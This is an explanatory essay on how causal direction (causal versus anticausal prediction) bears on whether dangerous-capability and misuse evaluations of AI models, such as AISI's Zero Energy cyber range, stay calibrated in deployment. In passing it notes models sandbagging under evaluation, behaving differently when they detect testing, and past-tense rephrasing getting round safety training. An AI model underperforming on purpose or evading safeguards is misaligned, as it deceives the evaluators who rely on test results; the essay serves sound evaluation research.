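# Causal and anticausal prediction, and whether dangerous-capability evaluations stay calibrated in new deployment settings

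## The prediction problem and the terms it needs

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Misuse evaluations test whether the model complies with requests for that help. Companies and governments run both under conditions they choose, mostly before a model's release. They then use the results to judge how much harm would follow once real users have the model, with tools, safeguards and defences that differ from those in the tests.

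That judgement is a prediction carried from one setting to another, and researchers in causal learning, a branch of machine learning, have studied such predictions in general. They distinguish causal prediction, which runs from causes to their effects, from anticausal prediction, which runs from effects back to their causes. They found that the direction determines which part of a predictor's accuracy can survive a change of setting. Most of this work concerns genetics, medicine and image recognition. No published study appears to apply it to dangerous-capability evaluations, so applying it to them is an inference that needs its own justification.

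A result from 1 December 2026 illustrates the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models beat the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 runs out of 12. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

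Someone then has to estimate how likely a damaging break-in becomes once the public can use GPT-6.2 Astra, or once a company runs it with its own tools and safeguards. The result of twelve out of twelve doesn't give that probability, partly because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further differences from a real target. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond to an intrusion. It was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

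All of that made the test easier than reality, but other differences made it harder. AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering the model could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore don't prove it is safe either, since a skilled attacker might succeed with a model that fails alone.

AISI had met the same difficulty in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. That network had no active defenders, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the result could not show whether the model would beat well-defended systems. Zero Energy made the test more realistic, but a gap between the test and real conditions remained. Evidence from outside the laboratory shows that capability and harm can also grow at different rates. Martin (2026), in *UK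 faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that in early November 2026 software vendors were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, but experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation.

### What evaluations measure, and what rests on them

Zero Energy tests a model acting alone, whereas an uplift study measures how much better people do at a task when they have access to a model. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* is an uplift study of hacking, and it recommends that evaluators make studies of people working with AI a standard part of cyber assessments.

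Misuse evaluations usually consist of harmful requests. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a set of 1,849 such prompts. The leading open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) gave a violating response 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. The paper also notes that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. The 44% is a rate among harmful requests, so it doesn't measure what share of all requests in ordinary use would end in harm.

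Companies use such tests to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic therefore had to make predictions about two quite different populations of users based on the same underlying capability.

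The predictions are often stated in words rather than numbers. In a later system card, the document a developer publishes about a model and its testing, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cyber evaluations. Such an estimate is hard to check against later outcomes because nobody has said what frequency "low" stands for.

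The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The report attributes this gap to three limitations.

- Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure. A model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score. In experiments, models have also "sandbagged", performing worse under evaluation than elsewhere.
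- A sound score may still say little about behaviour in use. In one study, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, with benchmark scores much like those of more reliable models.
- Testers cannot foresee every way a model might fail. Putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get round some safety training.

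Causal direction bears mainly on the second of these, where a score is meaningful in the test setting and the question is which part of its meaning will hold in the next setting. A benchmark that measures the wrong thing gives a misleading score even in the test setting, and a failure that nobody thought to test has no score.

### Calibration and discrimination

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025), a paper on medical prediction, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy, and a predictor can have one without the other. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, among all cases given a predicted probability of 10%, one in ten should turn out positive. Discrimination is how well the predictor separates positive cases from negative ones, regardless of the exact probabilities it assigns.

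In a hypothetical example, a misuse classifier (a model that scores prompts, conversations or accounts for harmful use) sorts 1,000 conversations into flagged and unflagged groups. Reviewers then establish which conversations were harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 780 | 800 | 2.5% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

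Measures of discrimination are calculated within each column of the table. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag, here 780 of 900, or about 87%. Both depend on where the operator sets the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. For the table, which has only two possible scores, the AUC is about 0.83.

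The classifier is perfectly calibrated if it gives every conversation the probability in the last column of its row, which is 40% for flagged conversations and 2.5% for all others.

Now suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 90% to the flagged conversations and 30% to the rest. The flagged conversations still score higher than the rest, so sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't change. But the probabilities now imply 420 harmful conversations (180 among the flagged and 240 among the rest) when there are 100, so the predictor discriminates well but is terribly calibrated. Another predictor gives every conversation a probability of 10%. Its calibration is perfect because 10% of all conversations are harmful, but its AUC is 0.5 because it gives harmful and harmless conversations the same score.

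Which failure matters more depends on the decision. A team choosing which conversations to review first can tolerate the inflated probabilities because the order is right, but someone estimating how much harm a release will cause can't, because the estimate would be too high.

X is the input to the predictor and Y is the outcome it predicts. Discrimination depends on P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs within each class of outcome, while calibration depends on P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the input. A new setting can change one of these without changing the other.

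### Two variables and an arrow

Predicting which one it will leave unchanged requires an account of how the data came about. The simplest such account is a causal graph, which shows each variable as a point and has an arrow from one point to another where changing the first variable would change the second. Correlation alone does not justify an arrow. The number of storks helps to predict the human birth rate, but a government could not raise the birth rate by importing storks.

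If X and Y are linked and nothing else influences both, two causal graphs are possible. A model that predicts Y from X works from cause to effect if the graph is X → Y, and from effect to cause if it is Y → X. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) bases its account of prediction on these two cases.

"On Causal and Anticausal Learning" points out that machine learning often involves predicting a cause from its effect, and gives the example of recognizing handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, the intention produces a movement of the hand, and the movement produces an image. The program receives the image, which is the effect, and has to recover the intended digit, which is the cause.

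"On Causal and Anticausal Learning" models how a cause C produces an effect E with the equation E = φ(C, N), where φ is a fixed rule and N is random noise unrelated to the cause. The rule and the noise together determine P(E | C), the probability of each effect given each cause, which the paper calls the mechanism. Its central assumption is that the mechanism is independent of P(C), the distribution of the cause. The effect still depends on the cause, but knowing how often each cause occurs gives no information about the effects it produces, and P(E | C) gives no information about P(C).

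They find this plausible for gene splicing, the process by which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. The basic machinery may well be stable across species even though the genomes it works on differ.

The assumption holds in only one direction. P(C | E), the probability of a cause given an effect, depends on both the mechanism and the frequencies of the causes, so it changes when either changes. In an example adapted from the paper, the cause Y is uniform between −1 and 1, and the effect X is Y plus noise that is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The average effect for a given cause is Y, a straight line. The average cause for a given effect is X only while X lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that interval, the line bends to half its slope because Y cannot go above 1 or below −1. A different range for Y would move the bend, even with the same mechanism.

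Schölkopf and colleagues offer an argument with some supporting data, and say that they prove no theorems. If the assumption is right, extra unlabelled inputs should help in anticausal prediction, where P(X) carries information about P(Y | X), and should be useless in causal prediction. They tested this by sorting data sets from earlier studies by the direction of prediction. In one comparison, unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven anticausal sets (p = 0.0156), while nine causal sets showed little gain (p = 0.65).

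This evidence is encouraging but limited. With seven data sets, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value that a two-sided test of this kind can return. The sorting into causal and anticausal was partly subjective, and finding no gain on nine data sets does not prove that none exists. The assumption still rests mainly on its plausibility in each case.

### Why each kind of shift belongs to one direction

In causal prediction, the input X is the cause, and the mechanism is P(Y | X). A new setting brings a different mix of causes, so P(X) changes. Under the independence assumption, this gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change. When the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of the outcome given the inputs stays the same, the change is called covariate shift. For example, a hospital sees older patients than a family doctor does, but patients with the same age and cholesterol may have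 the same risk of a future heart attack in both places.

For any test with few data points, the fitted estimate of P(Y | X) may be inaccurate in a new setting even if the true P(Y | X) has not changed. The estimate fits best where the old inputs were common, but most of the new inputs may come from a region where the old data were sparse.

In anticausal prediction the outcome Y is the cause, and the mechanism is P(X | Y). A different mix of causes now means a different base rate, the share of cases that are positive. Label shift, which Schölkopf and colleagues call prior probability shift, is the case where the base rate changes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The probability that the predictor is meant to supply, P(Y | X), does change, and Bayes' rule gives the new value:

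P′(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P′(Y) / P′(X)

The prime marks the new setting. Suppose a sloppy stroke appears in 6% of written 7s and 2% of written 1s. If 7s and 1s are equally common, a digit with that stroke is a 7 with probability 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75%. If nine in ten of these digits are 1s and handwriting is unchanged, the probability is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.018), or 25%. A program that still reported 75% would be badly calibrated, though it would separate 7s from 1s as well as before.

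Covariate shift occurs in anticausal prediction only by coincidence. If digits cause images, a change in the mix of digits alters both P(X) and P(Y | X), whereas covariate shift requires P(Y | X) to stay fixed. It would stay fixed only if people's handwriting changed at the same time, by exactly the amount needed to cancel the effect of the new mix. Label shift in causal prediction requires a similar coincidence. Van Amsterdam uses this asymmetry to derive a theorem about which property, calibration or discrimination, each direction of prediction preserves.

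In common-cause prediction, X and Y share a cause, but neither causes the other. For example, yellow fingers (X) help predict lung cancer (Y) because smoking causes both. A change in how many people smoke can alter both P(Y | X) and P(X | Y).

### When the mechanism itself changes

Both arguments assume more than independence. Independence means that a new mix of causes gives no reason to expect a new mechanism, but the mechanism may still have changed. Van Amsterdam treats sameness across settings as an additional assumption, and it can fail. It fails under mechanism change, when the process that produces the effect from its cause differs in the new setting. The graph then has an arrow from the setting to the effect. Neither P(Y | X) nor P(X | Y) carries over, and data from the old setting cannot guarantee calibration or discrimination in the new one. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest ways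 to repair a predictor after some mechanism changes, but these require data from the new setting and further assumptions, such as that the noise adds to the effect.

Applying this reasoning to Zero Energy is an inference. If the cause is what a model can do and the effect is a successful break-in, then moving from the range to a company with a security team on watch doesn't change the model's abilities, but it does change what those abilities lead to. This is mechanism change, which the independence assumption doesn't help with.

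Independence between cause and mechanism is also harder to assume when people are part of the mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues find independence plausible for a mechanism of nature that stays the same whatever its inputs, as splicing machinery does when the genomes change. Defenders, however, adapt to changes in the cause. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, and those that follow this advice will alter the mechanism in response.

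## Working out which way causation runs in an evaluation

Predicting a cancer label from a photograph of skin can be causal or anticausal, depending on where the label came from. If a laboratory examined a biopsy, the label stands for the disease, which caused the lesion in the photograph, so the prediction is anticausal. If a dermatologist judged the lesion by eye, its appearance caused the label, so the prediction is causal. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use these two cases to show that the direction depends on how people collected the data. They also suggest testing the direction by asking whether editing the image beforehand could change the label. An edit could change the dermatologist's opinion but not the laboratory's result.

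Castro and colleagues set out six steps for researchers who work with medical images. Adapting them to AI evaluations is an inference, and it gives a procedure with four steps:

1. Name the input X. This is exactly what the predictor receives, such as one prompt, a whole conversation or a benchmark score.
2. Name the outcome Y. This is what somebody actually recorded, whatever the column in the data set is called.
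3. Ask which came first, and what produced the other. Then apply the editing test in both directions: would a changed X have led to a different Y, and would a changed Y have led to a different X?
4. List what differs between the evaluation and the deployment setting, and draw an arrow from the setting to each variable that a difference acts on.

The editing test is needed because the variable that comes first is not always the cause. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) treats the earlier variable as the likely cause only if the later one was a response to it, and not to something that influenced both. A capability score precedes any harm by months but does not cause it.

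For the last step, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what can differ: the people, the tasks, the organisation and its technology, and the AI system. Castro and colleagues name five kinds of shift according to where the difference acts. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Shift | What differs | Example for a misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
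| Population | The mix of inputs, where inputs are the cause | A coding product receives more security questions than a general chatbot |
| Annotation | How annotators turn an input into a label | Company policy forbids something that the test's guidelines allowed |
| Prevalence | The base rate, where the outcome is the cause | A smaller share of users intend harm |
| Manifestation | How the outcome shows itself | Malicious users learn to split a task into innocent-looking parts |
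| Acquisition | How the input records reality | The classifier receives only the last message of each conversation |

Population shift corresponds to covariate shift, and prevalence shift corresponds to label shift. Annotation shift and manifestation shift are both changes in mechanism, and Castro and colleagues see no way to correct either without strong assumptions or new labels.

### When text causes the label

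Many misuse data sets begin with a prompt, which an annotator then labels as harmful or harmless. The causal graph runs from the setting to the text and from the text to the label, and the mechanism that produces the label is an annotator applying a guideline. Predicting the label from the text is causal because rewriting the prompt may change the annotator's decision, while changing the label in the spreadsheet does not change the prompt.

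That remains true when the label is called "intent". In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic into benign, dual-use and malicious. The model assigned each label from the prompt alone, so the label reflects the model's classification of the wording. Yuan and colleagues add that the model was conservative and labeled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

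Human annotators are in the same position. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked people to infer each user's goal from the prompt, describe it in a sentence and label the prompt's harmfulness. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The new labels matched those in the original data set for only 72% of prompts. The texts were identical, so the difference came from the labelling, and the graph needs an arrow from the setting to the label. Disagreement is probably lower for ordinary prompts, because Ferrao and colleagues picked ones that a classifier found difficult.

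### When intent causes the text

Now suppose the outcome is what the user meant to do. The causal graph runs from the setting to the user's intent and from the intent to the message, much as the intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. Editing the message afterwards doesn't change what the user intended, so predicting intent from the message is anticausal.

Jin and colleagues use intent classification as an example of a task that can be causal or anticausal. It is anticausal if writers reveal their intent before writing, and causal if other people annotate the finished text. The direction therefore depends on what the label means, even if the classifier, its inputs and its scores stay the same. For example, a company is making a causal prediction if it estimates how many flagged conversations its reviewers will confirm, and an anticausal one if it estimates how many of those users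 are planning an attack.

Data in which the intent came before the text are scarce. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) created some for *OpenSafeIntent* by having a language model write benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task. With paraphrases, the dataset has 805 prompts in 115 sets. It is anticausal by construction because the intent existed before the text. But a model instructed to write a malicious prompt may write quite differently from a person hiding a plan, which would be manifestation shift.

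Evidence of a real user's intent is indirect, such as a later crime or a company's decision to ban an account, as in Anthropic's banned-account data. The direction of causation depends on what the investigators looked at. If they only read the conversations, their verdict is again an effect of the text. If they also had payment records or a police report, their verdict is closer to a biopsy result because it draws on evidence outside the text. Castro and colleagues describe the same difficulty with labels taken from radiology reports, which seem to be based on the scan alone but may rest partly on blood tests.

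### When capability causes both the score and the harm

Suppose X is a model's score on a hacking test and Y is the harm from hacking after its release. Correcting a marking error would change the score but not how dangerous the model is. The graph has arrows from the model's underlying capability to both the score and the harm, so predicting Y from X is common-cause prediction.

Some researchers already model the first half of this graph. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) infers a model's abilities from its test results, then uses them and the demands of a new task to predict performance on that task. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also treats benchmark results as products of hidden capabilities, and places model size upstream of those capabilities. Its author warns that the statistical model does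 not allow causal inference, so the arrows are assumptions that fit the data.

The causal link from capability to harm has even less support. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises safety benchmarks for relying on chains of proxies "whose validity is assumed rather than justified".

Companies complicate the causal graph by acting on the scores. A high score may lead a company to add safeguards, which may prevent harm, so the graph needs a path from score to safeguards to harm. An analyst who overlooked this path might find that high-scoring models caused little harm and wrongly conclude that the test measured nothing.

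The setting can also affect the score directly. A larger budget or better tools can raise the score without changing the model, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Castro and colleagues note that researchers often treat common-cause prediction as if it were anticausal. Doing so seems unsafe for capability scores, because van Amsterdam shows that a change in the common cause can affect both calibration and discrimination.

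### When the inputs are the causes of harm

An analyst can instead predict harm from its causes: the model's capability, the user's skill, the user's access to the model, the safeguards on it, and the target's defences. This prediction is causal because removing access or strengthening defences changes the harm that follows. Harm also changes later defences, since organisations repair what attackers exploited, so the variables in the causal graph need dates. For example, defences in June affect harm in July, which affects defences in August.

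Predicting risk from several causes avoids some obvious errors. A model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, so a test of knowledge alone overstates risk, as *FUSE* (2026) points out.

Adding defences as an input also changes how to classify a difference between settings. Moving from the Zero Energy range to a company with security staff is a mechanism change if capability is the only input, but a change in the mix of causes if defences are an input too. This is an improvement, but if every test ran without defenders, nobody can estimate their effect from the data, however good the graph is.

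Separate studies might supply the missing evidence, but their results can't always be combined. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two sound results can be chained only if the system, population, conditions and outcome at the end of the first match those at the start of the second. For example, a safeguard's success against novices using one model can't simply be combined with the uplift that experts get from another.

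Nobody observes capability directly, so analysts use a test score in its place. The score is an effect of capability and not a cause of harm, so the prediction is only partly causal.

### What the evidence from language tasks supports

Jin and colleagues examined whether this classification makes a difference to results in published work on language processing. They classed summarization and grammatical tagging as causal, because a person writes the summary or the tags after seeing the text. They classed review sentiment as anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion comes before the review.

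They then compared how much causal and anticausal tasks gained from domain adaptation, in which developers adjust a model trained on one source of data, such as news, to work on another. If the mechanism that turns X into Y is the same for both sources, adaptation should work better for causal tasks. The average gain was 5.18 points over 22 causal cases and 1.26 points over 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023).

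This is weak evidence. The standard deviation among the causal cases was 6.57 points, larger than their average gain, so a few very successful cases could account for much of the difference. If the reported figures are accurate and the cases are independent, a 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 1 to 7 points. Jin and colleagues found the papers through keyword searches, and they acknowledge possible selection bias and unequal research effort across tasks. The two groups also differ in the kind of task as well as in causal direction, since writing a summary is a very different problem from choosing between "positive" and "negative".

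Even the sorting of cases into causal and anticausal is open to doubt. In *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, a thesis that includes this study, Jin (2024) returns to sentiment analysis as a task whose causal direction is not obvious in advance. There are 11 anticausal cases, so reclassifying a handful could change the result.

The size of the gain is also ambiguous. If P(Y | X) is the same in both sources, a model should do fairly well without adaptation, which leaves less to gain. The study measured improvements in performance, so it doesn't test whether calibration holds in a new setting.

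Jin and colleagues did find the expected difference when they added unlabelled text, which improved results by an average of 1.70 points in 50 anticausal cases and 0.04 in 55 causal ones (p = 0.011). Schölkopf and colleagues had found a similar pattern in mostly numerical data. Together, these results make it reasonable to record the causal direction of a data set, but they don't justify trusting a forecast of harm because someone has classed it as causal.

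### Mixed inputs

Real predictors often use both causes and effects of the outcome. A diagnostic model may use a patient's age, which influences the chance of disease, and a fever, which the disease causes. A misuse classifier might receive a user's occupation, which may influence intent, and the user's messages, which result from that intent. Other inputs are harder to classify as causes or effects. A new account looks like background information, but someone the company has already banned may have opened it to continue their misuse.

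Suppose A is a cause of the outcome Y, X is an effect of Y, and A influences X only through Y. Then

P(A, Y, X) = P(A) P(Y | A) P(X | Y)

In the misuse example, the three factors describe who signs up, how often such people intend harm, and how they write when they intend it. A new setting can change any of these factors. Calling the whole predictor "causal" or "anticausal" would hide this, so the analyst has to ask of each factor whether the setting changes it.

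### Samples selected on the outcome

Choosing which cases to keep can also add an arrow to the graph. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers of medical scoring tools often train them on more evenly balanced classes than the tools will meet in use. Evaluators of misuse classifiers have a similar incentive to balance the classes, because a random sample of traffic may contain very little misuse.

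Sampling can make a causal problem behave like an anticausal one. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 conversations are harmful, and 40% of flagged conversations are harmful. An evaluator keeps all 100 harmful conversations and a random 100 of the 900 harmless ones. The sample then contains 80 flagged harmful conversations and about 13 flagged harmless ones, so 86% of its flagged conversations are harmful. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same on average. This happens whether the text caused the label or the intent caused the text, because the evaluator's choice depended only on the outcome.

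Selection on the input has a different effect. Ferrao and colleagues kept prompts that a classifier had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. That choice depended only on the text, so it doesn't change how annotators would label a given prompt, but it fills the sample with hard cases.

Selection that depends on both the label and another attribute is the most troublesome case. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a data set limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many reviews, but most romantic comedies do, then horror will be associated with high ratings in the sample even if it isn't among films in general.

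Something similar probably affects *OpenSafeIntent*. Uppaal and colleagues had a second language model guess the intent behind each prompt, and they discarded sets that still failed this check after revision. This makes the test material cleaner, but it removes prompts whose wording conceals their intent. A classifier could therefore discriminate better on the remaining prompts than on prompts from people who have reason to hide their intent.

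Refusals also select which cases evaluators judge. If they judge harm only in the answers a model gives, a model that refuses nearly everything leaves them with a few unusual answers. *FUSE* avoids this by measuring harm on a separate set of open-ended questions.

### How a wrong graph would show itself

Data from one setting usually can't show which way causation runs. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that with two variables and no further assumptions, either direction can produce the same data. If we also assume, for example, that noise is added to the effect, often only one direction fits the data, but it is hard to see how to apply such an assumption to whole conversations.

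Experiments are more informative. Evaluators can rewrite prompts and send them to new annotators, or have annotators relabel the same prompts under the deployment company's policy. If the labels change under the new policy, the graph needs an arrow from the setting to the label. To test a capability score, developers could train a model on the test's format and then measure its performance on different tasks that need the same ability. If the score rises but performance on those tasks does not, the score was not a cause of that performance.

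Testing the classifier in a second setting also helps check the assumed causal direction. In van Amsterdam's framework, a change in the mix of causes preserves calibration in causal prediction and discrimination in anticausal prediction. Suppose an analyst assumes that text causes the label in a misuse classifier, but in a new product the classifier's discrimination (AUC) holds while its calibration fails. That pattern is evidence against the assumption, although sampling on the outcome could also have produced it. If both calibration and discrimination fail, the explanation could be a common cause, a mechanism change or mixed inputs, and the pattern alone can't distinguish them. If both hold, van Amsterdam concludes that the settings were too similar for a useful test.

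The check can also give a false alarm. A classifier that is badly calibrated for a few kinds of input will look worse on average when those inputs become more common, even if the causal graph is right.

Checking this also requires outcomes from the new setting, which deployed systems rarely supply. A company that reviews only flagged conversations learns how many flags were correct but nothing about the harmful conversations the classifier missed. It can therefore partly check calibration, but it can't calculate sensitivity or the AUC over all its traffic.

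## What a change of setting leaves intact

Van Amsterdam gives short proofs that a change in the mix of causes preserves calibration in causal prediction and discrimination in anticausal prediction. The discrimination result holds for any score, but the calibration result holds only for a predictor that already gives the correct probability for every input.

Discrimination is the simpler case. Let f(X) be the probability that the predictor assigns to input X, and let τ be the threshold above which an operator counts a case as positive. Then

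sensitivity = P(f(X) > τ | Y = 1)

specificity = P(f(X) ≤ τ | Y = 0)

In anticausal prediction, Y causes X, so a change in how common each value of Y is leaves P(X | Y) unchanged. The scores within each class keep the same distribution, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same at every threshold, as does the AUC, provided both settings contain positive and negative cases. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) gives a matching result for credit scoring, where banks adjust predicted default probabilities to a new default rate. If only the base rate has changed, the adjustment doesn't alter the AUC.

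For calibration, van Amsterdam defines the error at a single input x as

ξ(x) = |f(x) − P(Y = 1 | X = x)|

and the overall error as the average of ξ(x) over the inputs that occur in a setting. In causal prediction, a new mix of causes changes how often each x occurs but not P(Y = 1 | X = x), so ξ(x) is the same as before for each x. If it was zero for every input in the old setting, and the new setting brings no other kinds of input, the average is still zero.

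### A diagnosis at three base rates

Van Amsterdam illustrates both results with simulated patients. In the anticausal simulation, Y is a disease (1 if present, 0 if absent) and X is a measurement that the disease raises. X follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean equal to Y, so healthy people average 0 and ill people average 1. The base rate is one in five in a screening programme, one in three in general practice, and one in two in a hospital.

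The difference in measurement between a random ill person and a random healthy one is normal with mean 1 and variance 2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The base rate doesn't appear in the calculation, so the AUC is the same in all three settings.

The probability of disease for a given measurement does depend on the base rate:

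| Measurement | Screening (20% ill) | General practice (33% ill) | Hospital (50% ill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 58% | 73% |

A measurement of 0.5 lies halfway between the two averages and is equally likely in ill and healthy people. It therefore leaves the probability of disease at the base rate, which is 20% in the screening programme and 50% in the hospital.

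Suppose the hospital uses a model fitted to the screening data. The model would predict an average risk of about 25%, even though half the hospital's patients are ill. It would still rank those patients as well as any model could from this measurement. Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule, as long as P(X | Y) has stayed the same.

Assuming that P(X | Y) stays the same in a new setting is sometimes reasonable. One of van Amsterdam's examples is a blood test for a sexually transmitted disease, used first on the general public and then in a clinic for people with HIV. The clinic's patients have had such an infection before, which makes a new one more likely. If the test reacts to the new infection in the same way whatever the patient's history, only the base rate differs. If HIV affected the test result, P(X | Y) would differ as well.

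### A risk forecast with a changing spread

In the causal simulation, each person has some probability of a future illness, and the input is a number that determines this probability. The three settings differ in how these probabilities are spread across people. A model fitted in one setting remains calibrated in the others, as the theorem implies, but its AUC changes.

The reason is easier to see with some arithmetic. Tasche shows that when a predictor gives correct probabilities, the distribution of those probabilities is enough to determine its AUC. His expressions simplify to

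AUC = 1/2 + D / (4m(1 − m))

where m is the average risk and D is the average difference in risk between two people chosen at random. With the parameters that van Amsterdam lists, the AUC comes to about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital. Average risk is one in three in both general practice and the hospital, so the base rate can't explain the drop between them. The hospital patients simply have more similar risks, which makes them harder to rank.

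A falling AUC is therefore not evidence of a fault in a causal predictor, and van Amsterdam argues that it may not justify refitting the model. The AUC can also rise in a new setting if people's risks are more spread out there. It can stay the same if two changes in the spread of risks happen to cancel, but this can't be relied on.

### Calibration of the score alone

It is easy to read too much into the calibration half of the result, because "calibrated" has more than one meaning. Suppose a company wants to forecast how often an AI agent's tasks end in harm. Half the tasks in testing are of a type with a 10% risk, and half are of a type with a 50% risk. A forecaster who ignores the type assigns 30% to every task. In the test, 30% of tasks do end in harm, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated by the definition in the first section.

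In deployment, 80% of tasks are of the safer type. The rate of harm is now

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

and the forecast of 30% is much too high. Nothing has gone wrong with the causal assumptions. The prediction runs from cause to effect, the mechanism is the same, and only the mix of causes has changed, yet calibration is lost.

The theorem still holds because it assumes more than Van Amsterdam's formal definition of calibration requires. That definition, like the one in the first section, only requires the average outcome among cases with the same predicted probability to equal that probability. His Theorem 1 requires f(x) to equal P(Y = 1 | X = x) at every input x. The constant forecast meets the definition but not the theorem's condition, since it is wrong by 20 percentage points for both types of task. By the theorem's error measure, it was already miscalibrated before the setting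 changed.

Statisticians call these two standards "moderate" and "strong" calibration. They are the upper two levels of a hierarchy set out in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, a conference abstract by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues. The lowest level requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall event rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of prediction models in joint surgery, describes moderate calibration as agreement between predictions and event rates at each predicted risk, and strong calibration as agreement for every combination of inputs. The theorem requires strong calibration, which Van Calster and colleagues say "occurs only in utopia".

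The constant forecast is an extreme case of a general limit. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains that calibration is a guarantee about averages over a population, so a calibrated predictor can be wrong about a small group within it. A misuse classifier has this problem whenever it gives the same score to conversations with different risks. Suppose a score of 40% covers equal numbers of students' security questions, 10% of which are harmful, and requests for working attack code, 70% of which are harmful. If a new product attracts three requests for attack code for every student question, 55% of conversations with that score will be harmful. The score stays calibrated only if the mix of conversations behind each score stays the same, or if the changes happen to cancel.

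Forecasts of 10% for the safer type of task and 50% for the riskier type remain calibrated at any mix of the two, but their discrimination changes with the mix. If the company flags every task of the riskier type, sensitivity falls from 83% in testing to 56% in deployment, because more of the harm now comes from the safer type. Specificity rises from 64% to 88%.

Multicalibration, as Gopalan and Hu describe it, is a middle course between one forecast for everybody and the right forecast for every input. The developer chooses a large collection of subgroups and requires calibration within each. For predictors that forecast quantiles of an outcome, *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a bound on the error of a version of this in new settings. Let h(x) be a weight that turns the old mix of inputs into the new one. If the developer calibrated with an error of less than α against a collection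 of functions that includes h, then the error in the new setting is less than α / E[h(X)], where the average is over the old inputs.

Suppose a new product serves only one group of users, who made up 5% of the old data. Then h is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, so the denominator, E[h(X)], is 0.05. A guarantee of 1 percentage point in the old setting becomes one of 20 points in the new one. The actual error may be much smaller, but the old guarantee can't rule out an error close to 20 points. Before calibrating, developers therefore need to consider which groups a deployment might concentrate on and collect enough data on them.

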